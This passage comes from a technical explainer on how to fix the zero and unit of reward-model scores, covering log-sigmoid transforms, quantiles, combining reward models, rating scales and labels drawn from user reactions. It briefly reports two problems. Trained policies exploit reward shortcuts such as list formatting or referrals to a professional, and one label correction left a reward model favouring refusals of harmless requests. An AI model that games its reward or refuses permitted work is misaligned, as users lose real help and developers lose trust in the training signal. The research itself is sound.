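| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

The raw score rises by 2 points from each row to the next. Well below the reference, u rises almost as fast as the raw score, but above the reference it soon levels off. The transform therefore keeps the order of the responses but removes most of the score difference between a good response and a very good one.

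The formula follows from a particular goal for training. Suppose a response counts as good if people would prefer it to the reference, and the developer wants the starting language model's responses with the bad ones filtered out. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each response should be proportional to

π_0(y | x) × P(good | x, y),

where π_0 is the starting model. With a reward of u and a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy is proportional to π_0(y | x) × exp(u(x, y)). The two expressions match when u is the log of P(good | x, y), and the Bradley-Terry formula gives that probability as sigmoid(score − reference score).

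Wang, Nagpal and colleagues show the effect with two responses, one that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. The raw scores differ by 2.3, so at β = 1 training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by 10, while training on u multiplies them by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart, so the smaller change seems safer.

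The transform needs a reference for each prompt because its slope depends on the score. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, both margins were 1. Without centering, log sigmoid turns A's scores of 5 and 4 into values 0.011 apart, and B's scores of −2 and −3 into values 0.92 apart. The push towards the better response would be about 80 times as strong for B, purely because the two prompts have different offsets.

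Experiments support this analysis. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model by reinforcement learning, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference score for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that".

The transformed reward gave a higher win rate over the starting model than the raw reward did, at every distance from the starting model. In a separate test on helpfulness, centering alone made no difference, as expected, because an offset doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty. Applying the log sigmoid without centering made results worse.

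The transformed reward also led to fewer shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. A prompted language model and a larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the results, so the gains still need to be checked against human judgement.

If the reference is too low, nearly every response beats it and training has little left to improve. If it is too high, u is almost a straight line and the transform has almost no effect.

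### Quantiles among reference responses

A response's quantile is the share of reference responses that score lower than it does. The score of 3.1 on prompt C and the score of −1.4 on prompt D are each higher than 18 of the 20 reference scores for that prompt, so both become 0.90. Zero means the response scores below every reference, and 1 means it scores above them all. Offsets and scale have no effect, because the quantile depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt.

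InfAlign (2024) trains on scores that are first converted into quantiles, then reshaped to suit how the developer will use the policy, for example in best-of-n sampling. Quantiles are convenient for best-of-n because a response at quantile q beats n − 1 new reference responses with probability q^(n − 1). In best-of-4, this probability is 73% for a quantile of 0.90 and 97% for 0.99.

QRPO (2025) relies on another property. The quantiles of the reference responses themselves spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The term Z(x) in the formula for the best policy, which is normally too expensive to compute, is then the same for every prompt:

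Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1),

or 1.72 at β = 1. DPO needs pairs of responses to make this term cancel, whereas a method that knows Z can train on the reward of a single response.

A quantile discards the distance between scores. If all 20 references score within 0.1 points of each other, a response 0.2 points above the best one has a quantile of 1, although the Bradley-Terry formula gives it only a 55% chance of beating that reference. Further improvement leaves the quantile at 1, so a policy that already outscores all its references gets no useful signal.

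Quantiles estimated from few references are also imprecise. With 18 wins out of 20, the true win rate could easily be from 70% to 97%.

Here are the results of each conversion for the two responses, using the average reference score for the log-sigmoid transform.

| Conversion | Response to C | Response to D | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | −1.4 | None |
| One shift for all prompts | 3.6 | −0.9 | As good as the average reference text overall |
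| Subtracting the prompt's reference average | 1.5 | 1.2 | As good as the average reference for that prompt |
| Log sigmoid of the centered score | −0.20 | −0.26 | Certain to beat the reference (a limit) |
| Quantile | 0.90 | 0.90 | Worse than every reference for that prompt |

The last three conversions give similar values for C and D, but the responses may not be equally good. If the starting model answers C well and D badly, a value of 0.90 means an excellent answer to C and perhaps a wrong one to D. If the model can't answer either prompt, both responses may be poor.

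A reference of known quality avoids this problem. The stock refusal in the harmlessness experiment is a good example, because it is harmless whatever the prompt. No single answer is helpful for every prompt, so to measure helpfulness, someone has to write or check a reference answer for each one.

### Combining several reward models

Anchors can matter even in best-of-n sampling if the developer uses more than one reward model. A weighted sum of raw scores doesn't need a fixed zero, since each model's offset adds the same amount to every response's total. But the sum lets a high score on one property make up for failure on another.

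Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give an example in which each response has some chance of beating a reference on each of two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Sum of raw scores, relative to the references | Product of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Unbalanced response | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

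The raw sums are equal. Adding the log-sigmoid values is the same as multiplying the chances, and the product is 1.8 times as large for the balanced response. This product is the chance that the response is good on both properties if the two judgements are independent for a given response. They may not be independent if, for example, annotators who like an answer are less likely to notice that it is dangerous.

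Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the sum of log-sigmoid values in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, most clearly when reinforcement learning had moved the policy far from its starting point.

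Some developers train several reward models on the same data and use the lowest score, so that a response does well only if all of the models score it highly. This rule fails if the models have different offsets. Suppose one model scores two responses 5 and 4, and another, which disagrees about the order, scores them −3 and −2. The second model's scores are lower for both responses, so the first model has no influence. If each model's scores are shifted to average zero, they become 0.5 and −0.5 for the first model and −0.5 and 0.5 for the second. The lowest score is then −0.5 for both responses, which reflects the disagreement.

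Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), who combined reward models in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with the offsets during training. They added a penalty to the pairwise loss:

penalty = η × (r_good + r_bad)²,

where η is a small positive number. With η = 0.01, scores of 5 and 4 have a penalty of 0.81, and scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have none. The margins are equal, so training now favors the scores around zero. The optional loss in Hugging Face's TRL library takes the same form.

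Zero then marks the midpoint of a typical training pair. The penalty doesn't fix the unit, since scores of 5 and −5 add up to zero just as 1 and −1 do. It also pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are useless, so it discourages the model from learning real differences between prompts.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Training pairs that compare responses to different prompts can link scores across prompts. A single shift for the whole model is then enough to fix the zero.

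Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, cross-prompt pairs also get more accurate labels. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, which makes the better one easier to pick. If quality varies as much between prompts as within them, and both kinds of variation follow bell curves, annotators who label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly should label about 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

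Sun and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets, with responses from three open language models, each with and without fine-tuning. They used existing reward models in place of annotators to label 40,000 pairs. They then trained new reward models on these labels and used them to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The models trained on cross-prompt pairs chose better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

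Cross-prompt pairs had the greatest advantage when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. In one test, the researchers scored ten responses to each prompt and paired the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often couldn't improve on the base model's responses, while those trained on cross-prompt pairs still could. When the researchers paired the best and worst of the ten instead, cross-prompt pairs had little advantage. Randomly chosen pairs were about as similar in quality as the middle pairs, so the test with middle pairs is probably closer to normal practice.

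Best-of-500 sampling doesn't compare scores between prompts, so these results are evidence that cross-prompt pairs improve rankings within a prompt, but not that the new scores have a common zero. If the reward models that supplied the labels had arbitrary offsets, the new models would have learned them.

People may also find cross-prompt comparisons harder than the theory assumes. In the proof, accuracy depends only on the gap in quality, but it isn't obvious how an annotator should compare a good poem with a nearly correct proof. A rule such as "which response serves its user better?" gives annotators a common standard, though they may still disagree about how to apply it.

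### Training on ratings, with or without pairs

When a reward model is trained by regression on ratings, the descriptions on the rating scale set the zero and unit of its scores. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale of HelpSteer2, 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. A developer can then set a threshold of 3 and explain what it means.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) adds comparisons between the same responses that annotators rated for HelpSteer2, which allows a fair test of training on ratings against training on comparisons. Annotators rated both responses to a prompt, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and measured their accuracy on the first RewardBench.

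| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pairs, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Pairs, with m subtracted from the margin | 91.5% |
| Pairs, with the loss multiplied by m | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs with the loss multiplied by m | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1% |

Here m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. Multiplying the loss by m has the same effect as showing the model strong preferences more often. For a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 1 and an m of 3, the loss is 0.94, compared with 2.13 when m is subtracted inside the sigmoid.

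The model trained on ratings was about as accurate as the best one trained on pairs alone, so fixing the zero didn't make the rankings worse. The smaller differences in the table may not mean much, because the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model.

The most accurate model started from a regression model trained on ratings, which improved its ranking but did not preserve the meaning of the scores. The regression model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4. The researchers then trained it on pairs and extrapolated, moving its weights further in the direction in which this training had changed them. On RewardBench, the final model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the good or the bad one in its pair.

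A developer who needs both could train on the two losses together, or fit the final scores to ratings again. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering data with an absolute threshold and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with their final model raised a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 55.7 to 85.0. The algorithm compared each response with three others to the same prompt, so the lost anchor didn't matter.

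### Are ratings too noisy to serve as an anchor?

The usual objection to using ratings as an anchor is that they are inconsistent, which is also why developers came to prefer comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* offers some evidence on this, since three to five annotators judged each pair by both rating and comparison. It measures agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

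| Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All preferences, including strength | 0.489 |
| Preferences after removing outlying annotations and the most disputed pairs | 0.843 |
| The same, also removing pairs with no overall winner | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings | 0.791 |

Annotators agreed more on comparisons than on ratings only after the researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still differed widely. The final figure also leaves out the 22% of pairs with no overall winner, which were the hardest to judge. Annotations for the ratings had been selected in a similar way, so their 0.791 is more comparable to the filtered figures for comparisons than to the unfiltered 0.489.

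The two kinds of judgement also gave similar information. Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. Both kinds slightly favoured the response shown second. It won 41.6% of comparisons, against 36.5% for the first, and had the higher rating in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9%.

Comparisons added detail to the ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on a winner in 45.5% of cases. This may explain why training on ratings and then on pairs gave the best accuracy.

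But the evidence addresses only part of the objection. The same people rated the responses and then compared them, so some of the correlation may come from their wish to be consistent. The correlation is also based on differences between two responses to the same prompt, whereas an anchor has to be reliable across prompts. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings hardly varied between prompts, so they may fix the unit better than the zero.

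A strict annotator who takes a point off both responses lowers their scores without changing the difference between them. If no one else rates the prompt, the reward model learns the strictness as a prompt offset. Averaging that annotator's ratings with those of two others who aren't strict reduces the error to a third of a point. The developer can also have every annotator rate the same 50 responses. If one annotator averages 3.4 and another 2.6, the difference comes from the annotators, and the developer can correct for it. Repeating these ratings every few months would reveal drift in the annotators' standards.

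These precautions seem worthwhile, since mean ratings improved selection in the experiments of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski even with only one rating per response.

### Labels for good, normal and bad

Three broad labels are easier to assign than precise ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that combines such labels with comparisons. Its language model reads the prompt and response, then assigns a probability to each digit from 1 to 9 as the next token. The score is the average of these digits, weighted by their probabilities.

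Suppose the model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, for a score of 7.2. It gives the rejected response equal chances of a 7 and a 3, for a score of 5. If we draw a digit for each response from these probabilities, the chosen response's digit is higher 80% of the time (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). Training on comparisons pushes this chance toward 100%.

Limiting scores to a range from 1 to 9 doesn't fix their level, because the loss is the same whether the model puts all its probability on 9 for the chosen response and 8 for the rejected one, or on 2 and 1. Quality labels fix the level by assigning bad responses to the digits 1–3, normal ones to 4–6 and good ones to 7–9. Training favors putting probability on the digits that match the label, but it still pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down somewhat. A score above 7 then means that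 the response resembles those labelled good.

The researchers tested this with 100 responses that experts had selected as good and 100 as bad. Without the labels, a 32-billion-parameter model usually scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5, probably because it had already learned what high and low marks mean. With the labels, scores for the good responses moved towards 7–9 and scores for the bad ones towards 1–3.

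They also checked how well the model's probabilities for the three categories matched labels verified by GPT-4o and people. The calibration error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% after adding the labels. These results are encouraging, but the 200 test responses were clear cases, and a threshold is hardest to apply near the boundary.

The labels had a mixed effect on ranking. They raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 66.1 to 67.3 on a benchmark with checkable answers, but lowered it from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench. The researchers suspect noise in the labels, most of which came from an AI model, with some manual correction.

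More careful manual labels gave more consistent gains on role-playing dialogues. About half of the training data had labels, and the rest was ordinary comparisons. Annotators considered the top-scoring response to a test question good 55.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% without the labels and 51.2% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Labelling only part of the data can therefore help, which reduces the number of labels needed for the anchor.

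### Learning from users' reactions

Peng and colleagues took the labels for WildReward from ordinary conversations instead of hiring annotators. An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the user's reaction to each response into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, no clear reaction, engagement, or satisfaction. The researchers discarded the unclear cases and numbered the remaining levels 1 to 4, which left about 186,000 labelled responses.

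WildReward uses ordinal regression, which predicts the chance that the grade is above each level. The score is

1 + P(grade above 1) + P(grade above 2) + P(grade above 3).

With chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. A score of 1 means certain rejection and a score of 4 means certain satisfaction. Scores in between are harder to interpret, since 2.5 could mean equal chances of correction and engagement, or of rejection and satisfaction. The formula also treats the steps between levels as equal, although the training loss doesn't require that.

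The scores ranked responses well in some tests. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight other reward models. On RewardBench it reached 86.0%, well below the best model's 95.1%. Its margins were better calibrated than ArmoRM's, which had a calibration error of 8.8%. None of these tests measured whether its scores were comparable across conversations. WildReward did better in the test described earlier, which did measure this.

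User reactions are an uncertain anchor for scores because satisfaction isn't the same as quality. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The scale leaves out answers that received no clear feedback, many of which may be acceptable.

A few wrong labels can also have a large effect. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues looked for such cases and corrected the labels on 572 of them, about 0.3% of the dataset. The corrections raised the share of test pairs in which the 4-billion-parameter model preferred the correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But they also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests that the model should answer from 97.0% to 72.0%. Anyone who sets a pass threshold on satisfaction scores should test safety separately.

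Collecting labels from more users seems to help. Among datasets of the same size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models. This fits the idea that individual raters' habits matter less when no one person supplies many of the labels.

### Choosing an anchor for each use

To set a pass threshold, the developer needs labels that define what is acceptable or, for each prompt, a response that people have judged just good enough. A high quantile among the references isn't enough, because the references may all be unacceptable.

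Tracking a policy over time requires fixed references. If the developer draws new references from the current policy at every checkpoint, the average quantile stays at about 0.5 however much the policy improves. With saved responses from the starting model, the average begins at 0.5 and rises as the policy's scores improve. The reward model has to stay frozen too, because changing it could change the average even if the policy stayed the same.

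| Use | What the scores need | Suitable anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with one reward model | The right order within each prompt | None |
| Best-of-n with several reward models | A common unit, and a common zero if the developer adds log-sigmoid values or takes the lowest score | Comparable reference responses for each model and prompt |
| Filtering a dataset for the best responses overall | Scores that are comparable across prompts | Ratings or quality labels that apply one standard to all prompts, or cross-prompt comparisons |
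| Filtering for the best responses to each prompt | The right order within each prompt | None for a fixed number per prompt; saved reference responses for a quantile cutoff |
| A pass threshold | A cutoff that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses | Ratings with a description for each point, good and bad labels, or a just-acceptable response to each prompt |
| Tracking a policy over time | The same zero and unit at every checkpoint | A frozen reward model, a fixed set of prompts and saved reference responses |
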